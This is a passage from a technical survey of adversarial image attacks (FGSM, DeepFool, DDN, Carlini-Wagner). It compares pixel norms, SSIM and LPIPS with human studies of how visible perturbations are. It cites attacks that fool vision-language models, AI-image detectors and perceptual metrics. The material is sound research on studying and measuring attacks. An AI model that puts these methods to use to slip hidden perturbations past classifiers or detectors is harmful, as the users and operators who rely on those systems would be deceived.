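FGSM adds a fine grain of equal strength across the whole picture, but the grain is easier to see in smooth areas than in textured ones. Suppose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 1 level in a patch of clear sky and about 40 in a patch of grass. Randomly adding or subtracting 8 levels at each pixel raises the standard deviation to about 8 in the sky, but only to about 40.8 in the grass.

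Vision researchers call this effect masking. In *Image Quality Assessment* (2004), Wang, Bovik and colleagues explain that one component of an image makes another less visible if the two are close in position, fineness of detail or orientation. *GreedyFool* (2020) illustrates this by changing a block of 3 × 3 pixels by 100 levels. The block is easy to see in a smooth region and hard to find in a textured one. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) gives a similar example with a photograph of a room, where altered pixels stand out on a plain black bag but not on a cluttered desk. Both papers measure texture by the standard deviation of a pixel and its eight neighbours.

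Magnifying the local differences in a picture can expose a perturbation in smooth areas that is invisible at normal contrast. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) does this without comparing the picture to the original. Natural pictures are mostly smooth over short distances, so the magnified version can reveal that someone has altered the picture and what pattern they added.

An attacker can exploit masking by moving the change into textured areas. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2019) does this because better defences force attackers to make larger changes, which leave visible artefacts. FGSM cannot do this because its formula depends on the sign of each slope and ignores the picture around the pixel.

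The grain is also coloured. FGSM sets the sign of each change separately for red, green and blue, and Aksoy and Temizel point out that unequal changes to the three channels create artificial colours, which look like coloured snow. If the signs were independent, all three would match in a quarter of pixels, which would become lighter or darker, and the other three quarters would take on a tint. In a real network the signs for one pixel are probably related, so the tinted share may be smaller.

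Clipping also tints the brightest areas. In an overexposed cloud, all three channels are already at 1, so the attack can only lower them. Where it lowers only blue, the pixel turns yellowish, and where it lowers only red, the pixel turns towards cyan. If half the signs are positive, clipping removes half the changes and the cloud darkens by ε/2 on average. Black shadows become lighter in the same way.

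Much of this damage does little to change the label, because FGSM moves a channel by the full ε even if its slope is nearly zero. Suppose a tenth of the channels have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of 0.05. To a linear approximation, the weak channels then produce 31% of the attack's effect on the loss, but 90% of the squared error. Moving only the strong channels, by 1.45ε, would have the same effect on the loss with about a fifth of the squared error (6.8 dB less), but would raise the L-infinity norm by 45%.

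### The same norm, spread out or packed together

The L2 norm adds up squared changes regardless of where they are. Changing the 3 × 3 block in *GreedyFool*'s demonstration by 100 levels in all three colour channels gives an L2 norm of 2.04. Shifting every channel of every pixel in a 299 × 299 picture by one level gives 2.03. The first change can put a conspicuous speck in a clear sky, while the second is the smallest uniform change that an 8-bit file can store.

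Carlini and Wagner found a similar contrast with handwritten digits. They judged the changes made by their L0 attack to be noticeable. This attack concentrates the change on a few pixels and doesn't limit how much each one changes. Almost all the digits altered by their L2 attack look the same as the originals, and most changes made by their L-infinity attack also go unnoticed.

A perturbation with a larger L2 norm can replace an object if the change is concentrated in a small area. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph into a pineapple with an L2 change of 19, and a hermit crab into a strawberry with a change of 22. Random noise with the same norms was imperceptible. The objects have to be fairly small, because if each channel in the object changes by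 0.3, a change with an L2 norm of 19 covers only about 37 × 37 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues argue that any collection of pictures with small objects will have this problem, because a small L2 change can cover the object.

### Scores based on structure and on network features

Two other scores are meant to come closer to what people notice. Wang and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small windows and averages the results. In its usual form, the score for a window x of the original and the same window y of the altered picture is

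SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is a window's mean, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable where a window is dark or flat, and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Identical pictures score 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a photograph of boats, which they distorted in five ways with the same MSE of 210 on the 0 to 255 scale, or a PSNR of 24.9 dB. Their SSIM values ranged from 0.69 to 0.99:

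| Distortion | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.990 |
| Contrast stretch | 0.917 |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 0.775 |
| Blur | 0.705 |
| JPEG compression | 0.695 |

The brightness shift moves every pixel by about 14.5 levels in the same direction. An FGSM perturbation with an ε of 14.5 has the same L2 norm, L-infinity norm and PSNR. The two differ only in the signs of the pixel changes, so the brightness shift makes the picture look slightly brighter, while FGSM makes it look grainy.

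SSIM also accounts for some masking. If FGSM's signs are balanced and unrelated to the pattern in a window, the formula reduces to

SSIM = (2σ² + C₂) / (2σ² + ε² + C₂)

For the patches of sky and grass above, this gives the following values (again ignoring clipping).

| ε in levels | Sky | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

A photograph's average SSIM therefore depends heavily on how much of it is smooth.

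LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two pictures through a neural network and measures the distance between the outputs of its inner layers. The score is 0 for identical pictures and rises as they differ more. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as an alternative to pixel error, partly because blurring can change a picture's appearance a great deal with only a small L2 change. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of the layer outputs using part of a collection of 484,000 human judgements, most of them about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original.

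In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) measured both scores at ε = 8/255. Their attack changes how confident a model appears in its answer about a picture without changing the answer. They ran it on four models and three sets of questions, and compared the results with those from two harmless edits.

| Change to the picture | Mean SSIM | Mean LPIPS |
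|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.892 | 0.067 |
| JPEG compression at quality 95 | 0.967 | 0.006 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.696 | 0.074 |

Some pictures scored much worse than the averages, with an SSIM as low as 0.666 and an LPIPS as high as 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues write that the perturbation is visible on close inspection in a minority of pictures, and they do not claim that it is invisible. One-step FGSM at the same ε would probably score worse, because it moves every channel by the full 8 levels, while their attack takes 15 small steps and may move some channels less.

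SSIM overstates the effect of the crop. Cropping and resizing hardly change what a picture looks like, but they shift its details by a pixel or two, so SSIM compares windows that no longer line up. The crop scores far worse than the attack on SSIM, but about the same on LPIPS.

The scores disagree in the other direction in Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. They attacked programs that detect AI-generated pictures, using a limit of 3/255. SSIM stayed around 0.96, which suggests a milder change than Khanmohammadi and colleagues' at 8/255. But LPIPS was about 0.24 for one version of the attack and 0.38 for the other, roughly four to six times as high as in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' study. This may be partly because the second version uses LPIPS in its loss, so it may disturb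 the features that LPIPS compares. Demchenko and colleagues also found that JPEG compression had a lower LPIPS than their attack even when it left significant artefacts. An LPIPS or SSIM value measured for one attack at a given ε is therefore hard to apply to another attack.

### Raising ε from 2 to 128 levels

Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 2 to 128 levels on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. As in their tests described earlier, untargeted FGSM caused most of the drop in accuracy at the smallest ε. Accuracy then barely changed up to ε = 32, and fell slowly to almost zero at 128.

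The two drops probably have different causes. At 2 levels the PSNR is 42 dB, so the picture is almost intact and the errors come from the direction of the perturbation. Between 2 and 32 levels the L2 norm grows sixteenfold, but accuracy changes little. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the fall above 32 levels to the noise, which destroys the picture's content until people cannot recognise it either. At 128 levels the PSNR is about 6 dB before clipping. Lowering a channel in the darker half of the range takes it to 0, and raising one in the brighter half takes it to full brightness.

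The iterated attacks again needed a much smaller perturbation, especially the one aimed at the least likely class. The untargeted version was more effective than FGSM below 48 levels but stopped improving above that. Neither iterated attack destroyed the content of the picture, even at a high ε. In later experiments, Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below. They judged that a perturbation of this size would look like slight noise, if a viewer noticed it at all.

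Low accuracy at 128 levels is therefore weak evidence of flaws in the network. If people cannot tell that a picture shows a hamster, a classifier that mislabels it does no worse than a person would.

### When the new label is no longer wrong

A large perturbation can also make the picture recognisable as something else. If it turns an image of a cat into a convincing image of a dog and the classifier outputs "dog", the attacker has reached the target class without causing an error.

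An older, weaker attack by Papernot and colleagues partly drew the target digit. Starting from a completely black picture, it produced images that a classifier read as each of the ten digits, and for 0, 2, 3 and 5 a person could clearly recognise the digit too. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, none of the digits were recognisable.

Tramèr and colleagues deliberately looked for such changes. They wanted pictures whose true label changes while the classifier's prediction stays the same, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. Their automatic method, which doesn't use the classifier, takes a handwritten digit from MNIST and finds the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then changes the original to look more like that digit, within a limit on the perturbation. One of the researchers also altered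 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

They showed 40 people the altered digits mixed with unaltered ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the viewers gave the digit the same new label.

| Limit on the change | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0 | 55% | – |

None of the unaltered digits changed label. At ε = 0.4, someone can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a grey stroke at 0.4 on the black background, which is more than enough to turn one digit into another. The successful L0 changes altered 25.9 pixels on average.

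These limits are close to the perturbation sizes that attacks on MNIST use. One-step FGSM needed a mean ε of 0.26 for the random targets it reached, and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 33 pixels on average for the hardest target. At these sizes, the norm alone does not guarantee that the original label is still correct. The attacks did not necessarily change what the digits show, though. An attack follows the classifier's gradients, and the perturbation it finds may look like noise even though another of the same size would change the digit.

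The same problem affects defences. One defended network came with a proof that it would give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any perturbation up to ε = 0.4. On Tramèr and colleagues' 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the human viewers on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-made examples. The proof was mathematically correct, but it counted the original label as correct even after the digit had changed.

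There is less evidence for photographs, and Tramèr and colleagues take it from other researchers. One group found that a perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. Another group reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 at 25/255. So even Kurakin and colleagues' cap of 16 levels does not rule out a change of meaning, although random noise of that size has no meaning.

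A better distance measure would solve the problem if every picture with the same true label were closer to the original than every picture with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could always label a new picture correctly by finding the closest labelled example.

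## How well pixel distances match what people see

Tramèr and colleagues' proof is about a measure that would track what a picture shows. Researchers who study attacks usually make a weaker assumption, that people will miss a change with a small enough norm and notice one with a larger norm. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work for this assumption and left the search for a better measure to later research.

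Few papers have defended the assumption that pixel distances match human perception. Of the 32 papers surveyed in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), 27 measured attacks with a pixel norm. A fifth of these assumed that such norms match human perception well, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no reason. Goodfellow (2018) says in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that norms are practical because they are easy to implement and to study mathematically.

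*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) splits the assumption that pixel distances match what people see into two claims, and experiments with viewers contradict both. The first is that a small norm is sufficient for two images to look alike, which would mean that people never notice a change with a small norm. The second is that a small norm is necessary, which would mean that they always notice a change with a large one.

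### Raising a change until someone notices

Sen and colleagues measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a viewer reports seeing. They took photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat at Inception v3's input size and altered each in ten ways. Two were perturbations from FGSM and from a targeted iterated attack, which aimed at "guacamole" for the cat. The other eight changed a chosen set of channel values by equal amounts, raising those in the darker half of the range and lowering those in the brighter half. The sets ranged from a single red value to the whole picture.

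Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change to a picture step by step. They could go back to the original at any time, and they submitted the picture when the change first became noticeable. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed four attention checks, in which a picture suddenly became very noisy at the 20th step.

If people judged pictures by some norm, every change to the panda would become noticeable at the same value of that norm. The table shows five of the ten changes at the median point where participants noticed them, in levels out of 255. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The 3-norm is the cube root of the sum of their cubes, so large pixel changes count for more than they do in the L2 norm. Most of the norms in the table are calculated from the published medians.

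| Change to the panda | Channels changed | Change per channel | L1 | L2 | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered dots, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| Square of 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 184,000 | 1,050 | 188 |
| FGSM noise | 268,203 | about 4 | 1,068,581 | 2,060 | 257 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,550,000 | 4,920 | 613 |

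Participants could only just see the FGSM noise when it changed each channel by about 4 levels. Its L1 norm was then 120 times that of the three-colour dots, which were also only just noticeable. Across the five rows, the L1 norm varies by a factor of 285, the L-infinity norm by 14, the L2 norm by 9 and the 3-norm by 3.3. Sen and colleagues also found that the 3-norm fitted best across all their data, though it still varied widely. They had to leave out the trials in which a participant gave up. Most of these involved changes to a single red value, which many people could not see even at 128 levels.

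Changing the exponent would not solve the problem, because a norm does not depend on where the changes are. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat image, scattered at random in one version and around the eyes in the other. If every value changes by the same step, the two changes have equal norms whatever the exponent. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes at a step of 37 levels and the scattered change at 62.

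The panda results contradict every norm in two more ways. The two kinds of dots alter the same number of channels, but participants noticed the three-colour dots at about half the strength of the other dots. Any norm is also larger for a change to the whole picture than for an equally strong change to one square, but participants noticed the square at 6 levels and the whole-picture change only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

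These thresholds come from only three photographs, so they are rough guides for other pictures. Disagreement among viewers is unlikely to explain the mismatch between pixel distances and what people see. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) asked people to pick the altered pictures closest to an original. The participants' choices were consistent with one another but could differ from a ranking by L1 norm.

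### Equal norms, different content

Sharif and colleagues used larger changes and asked 399 people to say what each picture showed. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw adversarial examples designed to fool only a network, and a third saw pictures with changes of about the same norm that were designed to fool people as well. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Size of the change | Pictures | Unaltered | Designed to fool the network | Designed to fool people too |
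|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits in the last column, one of the researchers edited each picture by hand while watching the network's output. For the photographs, an algorithm kept the norm within the same limit but steered one set towards a high SSIM with the original and the other towards a low one. The changes to the photographs that fooled people were therefore the same size as the others, but they disturbed more of the picture's structure.

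Both limits for CIFAR-10 are much larger than an attack needs. The L2 limit of 6 is about 18 times the mean norm that Carlini and Wagner needed for a random target, and the L-infinity limit of 0.1 is nearly 8 times their mean. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people might be impossible at lower limits. They also stress that their results do not imply that earlier adversarial examples are visible, since an attack may produce an inconspicuous change even when its limit would allow a conspicuous one.

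Goodfellow uses MNIST digits to show that images of different classes can be a small distance apart. One 7 and one 9 have an L2 distance of only 3.21. Shifting every pixel of the 7 by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of 7, so by this measure the noisy copy is further from the original 7 than the 9 is. The L-infinity norm gives the sensible order, with distances of 0.25 for the noisy copy and 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow warns that uniform noise is a favourable case for L-infinity and that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

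### Large changes that people accept

Two pictures can also look alike when the norm of their difference is large. Sharif and colleagues point to small photographs that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. The altered photographs still look much like the originals, but the L2 distance between them is at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), Bhattad, Chong and colleagues changed the colours or textures of ImageNet photographs without limiting the size of the change in any norm. They showed 598 online workers pairs of an original and an altered picture for three seconds and asked which was realistic. Workers who cannot tell the two apart should choose the altered picture half the time.

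| Attack | Share of choices for the altered picture |
|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 50.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 49.7% |
| Changed colours | 47.6% |
| Changed textures | 43.3% |

The new colours and textures had much larger norms than the pixel attacks, but workers picked the altered pictures almost as often. Workers were asked about realism, not whether the two pictures differed. An umbrella can plausibly be red or blue, so a viewer may see at once that its colour has changed without knowing which photograph is the original. The experiment is therefore evidence that people may not suspect a large change, but it doesn't show that they fail to see it.

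### Ratings of attack noise

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested distance measures on images altered by real attacks. They ran six attacks, including FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, on 12 ImageNet photographs at five strengths each, producing 360 altered pictures. Eighteen viewers in a laboratory with controlled lighting saw each picture beside its original and rated the damage from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying).

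The table compares the average ratings with three norms and three other measures. MAD ("most apparent distortion") is an older image quality measure. The first correlation is calculated after a fitted curve converts each measure into a rating, while the rank correlation depends only on the order of the pictures. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Correlation after fitting | Rank correlation |
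|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible adversarial noise is, though they call L2 acceptable. Their results support a more favourable view of L2. All the pictures were the same size, so PSNR depends only on the L2 norm, and the two measures must rank the pictures in the same order. L2 appears worse than PSNR in the first column only because the fitted curve suits PSNR's decibel scale better than L2 distances. L2 also has a higher rank correlation than SSIM.

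L-infinity matched what people see least well, although it ordered Goodfellow's digits sensibly. This is probably because it depends only on the channel that changes most. FGSM changes almost every channel by the full amount, but a Carlini-Wagner perturbation with the same L-infinity norm may barely change most of them. L-infinity can therefore help rule out a redrawn digit but still be a poor guide to how noisy an image looks.

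Fezza and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for their ε values, which run from 0.002 to 0.4 for FGSM and up to 3 for an iterated attack. On a scale from 0 to 255, even 0.4 would be lost in rounding, so they probably used a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. FGSM's strongest setting would then be 102 levels on the first scale or 51 on the second. An ε of 3 is wider than the whole range on either scale, so it sets no limit. Not knowing the scale does not affect the rank correlations, because changing it multiplies every norm of a given kind by the same factor.

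### Why the two studies disagree about SSIM

SSIM correlates well with the ratings in Fezza and colleagues' study, but Sen and colleagues, who tested something different, advise against using it to define a small change.

Fezza and colleagues tested whether pictures with lower SSIM scores get worse ratings. Their pictures ranged from undamaged to very annoying, and FGSM's ε alone varied by a factor of 200. Over a range this wide, a measure can be far off on individual pictures and still rank most of them correctly. All six attacks also use the network's gradients to produce their noise, so their perturbations probably look more alike than the changes in Sen and colleagues' study.

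Sen and colleagues tested whether people start to notice quite different changes at the same SSIM score. On the panda, the scores at which they noticed FGSM noise and the change to the whole picture differed significantly. The formula in the previous section helps explain why. In a smooth, bright patch with an average of 200 levels and a standard deviation of 1, FGSM noise of 4 levels lowers SSIM to 0.79, while darkening the whole patch by 9.5 levels lowers it only to 0.999. The median participant could just notice both changes, so no single SSIM limit could suit both.

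Sharif and colleagues give further examples of SSIM misjudging different kinds of changes. When they swapped the faces of two actors, the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original photograph. When they instead added uniform noise to the photograph, the SSIM was only 0.87, although the picture still showed the same person. One of the slightly rotated and shifted pictures scored just 0.36.

### Spotting a change without the original

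In practice, a person checking a picture often has no original to compare it with. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed viewers 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean. The altered pictures came from an attack designed to mislead multimodal language models.

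| ε in levels | Altered pictures flagged | Unaltered pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42% | 2% |
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

If the false alarms were guesses, and viewers guessed just as often when they missed a change, they detected the changes in about 41% of the altered pictures at ε = 16 and 22% at ε = 8. Most changes therefore went unnoticed, even though the viewers knew to look for them. Still, 41% is too high to call the changes at ε = 16 imperceptible.

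These rates may look low next to the panda results partly because Sen and colleagues' participants could step back to the original and watch the noise appear. Their median participant noticed FGSM noise at 4 levels. The attack tested here also used only part of its budget. At ε = 16, its L2 norm, which Zhao and colleagues appear to scale for picture size, corresponds to about 11 levels per channel.

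Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks at the same ε of 16. They showed each participant ten pictures from each attack and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They told participants that half the pictures were perturbed, although all 40 were. Picking half the pictures fixes the average share picked per attack at 50%, so the shares measure only how visible each attack was relative to the others.

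| Attack | Scaled L2 norm | Share picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.061 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.044 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.037 | 30% |

All four attacks had the same L-infinity limit, so it could not predict these differences in visibility. The L2 norm separates the two more visible attacks from the other two, but it ranks AnyAttack and SSA-CWA in the wrong order.

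Some attacks can be much easier to spot than the family that *Pushing the Frontier* tested most closely. In a study reported in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged single pictures as original or modified. They flagged 81% of the pictures from the paper's own attack but only 8.5% of the unaltered ones. Several strong attacks that work directly on pixels had similar results to the paper's attack. The paper treats these results only as a rough indication because the study was so small.

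### Fooling the measure itself

LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features, matches human judgments of similarity more often than pixel distances do. But because it relies on a neural network, an attacker can also compute its gradient and use it to make LPIPS's scores wrong.

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used sets of three pictures, a reference and two distorted versions of it. They kept the 12,227 sets in which every human judge had chosen the same version as closer to the reference. They altered that version slightly until a similarity measure rated the other one as closer. Their version of FGSM could change each channel by at most about 6 levels, and their iterated attack by about 4. A third attack changed a single pixel and needed only the measure's scores, not its gradient.

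The table shows how often each measure originally agreed with the judges, and how often each attack then reversed a correct judgement.

| Measure | Agreed with people | Reversed by FGSM | Reversed by iterated attack | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

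LPIPS was the most accurate measure before the attacks, but the iterated attack reversed its judgements more than three times as often as L2's. DISTS, another measure based on a neural network, was nearly as accurate as LPIPS and more robust to all three attacks. Attacks can also transfer between measures. Ghildyal and Liu combined slight warping with pixel changes to attack one version of LPIPS, and the same perturbations changed up to 43% of a second version's correct judgements and 12% of L2's.

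All these attacks make a measure overstate a change that people would hardly see. They do not test the opposite failure, a conspicuous change with a low score, which would be more useful to an attacker trying to pass an LPIPS check. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye, without a viewer study, that their perturbations were imperceptible.

Sen and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when they measured distance by the last hidden layer of Inception v3, the network they had attacked. In the macaw image, people noticed scattered red dots at a median distance of 1.8, but they noticed noise from the iterated attack only at 13.6. An attack on a network has to disturb its features, so a distance based on those features can be large even when people barely see the change.

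### What a norm can compare

Norms work best for comparing changes of one kind. In Zhao and colleagues' study, doubling ε from 8 to 16 made pictures from the same attack easier to spot. In Fezza and colleagues' study, L2 ranked attack noise about as well as could be hoped from such a simple measure. Researchers need a separate limit for each kind of change. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) does this. Six election security experts looked at examples of each attack and voted on the largest setting they considered imperceptible, choosing 16/255 for an L-infinity attack and 2 for an L2 attack.

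Even when two changes differ in kind, a very large gap between their norms can show which is easier to see. For random targets on ImageNet, the L2 norm of one-step FGSM is 35 times that of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, while the just noticeable changes to the panda differ by only a factor of nine. The Carlini-Wagner mean is less than half the smallest L2 norm in the panda table, and FGSM's change is about four times as strong as the noise that the median participant noticed. The Carlini-Wagner pictures therefore almost certainly look cleaner. The gap between the iterated attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets is too small to show which pictures look closer to the originals.

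## Methods that look for the smallest change

The Carlini-Wagner attack takes thousands of steps per picture and needs a separate search for c, the constant that balances reaching the target label against keeping the change small. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, timed it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. The run took more than 35 hours on one graphics card.

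The search is hard to skip because the best c varies widely between pictures. On MNIST it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and networks trained to resist attacks often needed a higher value. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack for only 100 steps at a single c, it reached the hardest of 100 ImageNet targets for 66% of the pictures.

### DeepFool: jumping to the nearest boundary

An attack slightly older than Carlini and Wagner's has no such constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat every logit as linear around the current picture. The distance to the boundary with each wrong class i is then the fraction given earlier, the gap in logits divided by the length of the gradient difference. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance and jumps straight to its boundary:

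r = (Zₛ − Zᵢ) / ‖wᵢ‖₂² · wᵢ, where wᵢ = ∇Zᵢ − ∇Zₛ

After each step, DeepFool recomputes the gradients at the new image and takes another step, until the label changes. The steps tend to end exactly on the decision boundary, so the attack finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it.

In the four-pixel example, k's boundary is 0.25 away and t's is 0.416 away, so DeepFool moves toward k's boundary. It raises the first three pixels by 0.125 and lowers the fourth by 0.125. The logits are linear, so one jump is enough, and the extra 2% brings the L2 norm to 0.255. On real networks the attack usually needs fewer than three jumps. With two classes, it amounts to Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. DeepFool is greedy, so it may miss the smallest change.

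The L-infinity version moves every channel by (Zₛ − Zᵢ) / ‖wᵢ‖₁ in the direction of the sign of wᵢ. This step is like FGSM's, except that the attack calculates ε from the gap instead of taking it from the user. For k, ε is 5/40 = 0.125, the smallest value that works.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the L2 version of DeepFool with FGSM, using the smallest ε at which FGSM fooled a network on 90% of pictures. They divided each perturbation's L2 norm by that of the picture. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, this ratio averaged 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for FGSM, about 25 times as much. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues produced perturbations much closer in size to DeepFool's. On one CIFAR-10 network, the ratio averaged 0.024 for L-BFGS and 0.023 for DeepFool, but L-BFGS took over 50 seconds per picture and DeepFool took 1.1.

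### Giving DeepFool a target

DeepFool moves an image to the nearest wrong label, so it cannot target a chosen one. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) adapts it by computing each step only for the target label t and continuing until the network outputs t. This reduces computation because the attack no longer needs a gradient for every class. The user can also set a minimum probability for t.

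Their formula compares t only with the original class, s, so it fails in the same way as FGSM in the four-pixel example. The first jump brings t level with s at an L2 distance of 0.416, but k is then 1.92 ahead of both. Because the gap between t and s is now zero, the next jump has zero length and the label stays k. Moving further in the same direction would only increase k's lead over t. A real network's logits are curved, so the attack may not get stuck there, but the formula still ignores every class other than s and t.

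An earlier targeted version by Gajjar and colleagues had a similar weakness. According to Labib and colleagues, the basic method could get stuck at an intermediate label, so a recursive variant starts again from the altered picture. This solves the four-pixel example if each restart tries to raise the target's score above the current label's. The second jump then compares t with k, lowering pixel 3 and raising pixel 4 by 0.12. Further jumps alternate between the two competing labels and converge on the three-way tie that the Carlini-Wagner attack found, at 0.451.

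In one example from Labib and colleagues, DeepFool changed an image of a goose by 0.23%, and the network labeled it an albatross. The network gave "albatross" a probability of 48.57% and "goose" 48.51%. The targeted version changed the same image by 1.57%, and the network labeled it a mongoose with a probability of 95.10%. The targeted attack had to reach both a more distant label and a high confidence, so the sevenfold increase in the size of the change can't be attributed to the target alone.

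### DDN: adjusting the norm after every step

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues named their attack "decoupled direction and norm" (DDN) because the gradient sets only the direction of the perturbation. The perturbation's size depends on whether the previous image fooled the network.

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for t and scale it to a fixed length α. Move the perturbation by that much in the direction that lowers the loss.
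2. If the previous picture had the label t, reduce the allowed L2 norm by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to exactly that norm, keep the pixels valid, and round them to whole levels.

The allowed norm starts at 1, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. The attack returns whichever successful image from the run is closest to the original. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label instead, and any wrong label counts as a success.

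Carlini and Wagner avoided cross-entropy partly because they found it hard to balance against distance. DDN avoids this difficulty because it doesn't add the loss and the distance together. It also scales the gradient to a fixed length, so it doesn't matter that the gradient's original size can change by orders of magnitude during the search.

Suppose the attack already has the best direction and the boundary is 0.25 away. The first image is unaltered, so the allowed norm rises from 1 to 1.05, and then each success cuts it by 5%. After 28 steps it is 0.263. The next cut, to 0.2497, fails, so the norm rises back to 0.262. A cut and an increase together multiply the norm by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the norm at each new success is 0.25% smaller than at the last. By step 68 it is 0.25003. This calculation ignores rounding. Real runs also have to find the direction, but they do so during the same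 steps.

The table gives the median L2 norm for untargeted attacks, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets. For the medians, a failed attack counts as a very large change.

| Pictures | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.41 (54,007) | 2.29 (98) | 1.45 (100) | 1.43 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.150 (25) | 0.133 (100) | 0.132 (1,000) |
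| ImageNet | 0.398 (21,309) | 0.266 (41) | 0.323 (100) | 0.319 (1,000) |

With 100 steps, DDN took about ten minutes to attack the 1,000 ImageNet images. DeepFool had the smallest median perturbation on ImageNet, but it failed on 1.5% of those images and about a quarter of the MNIST digits.

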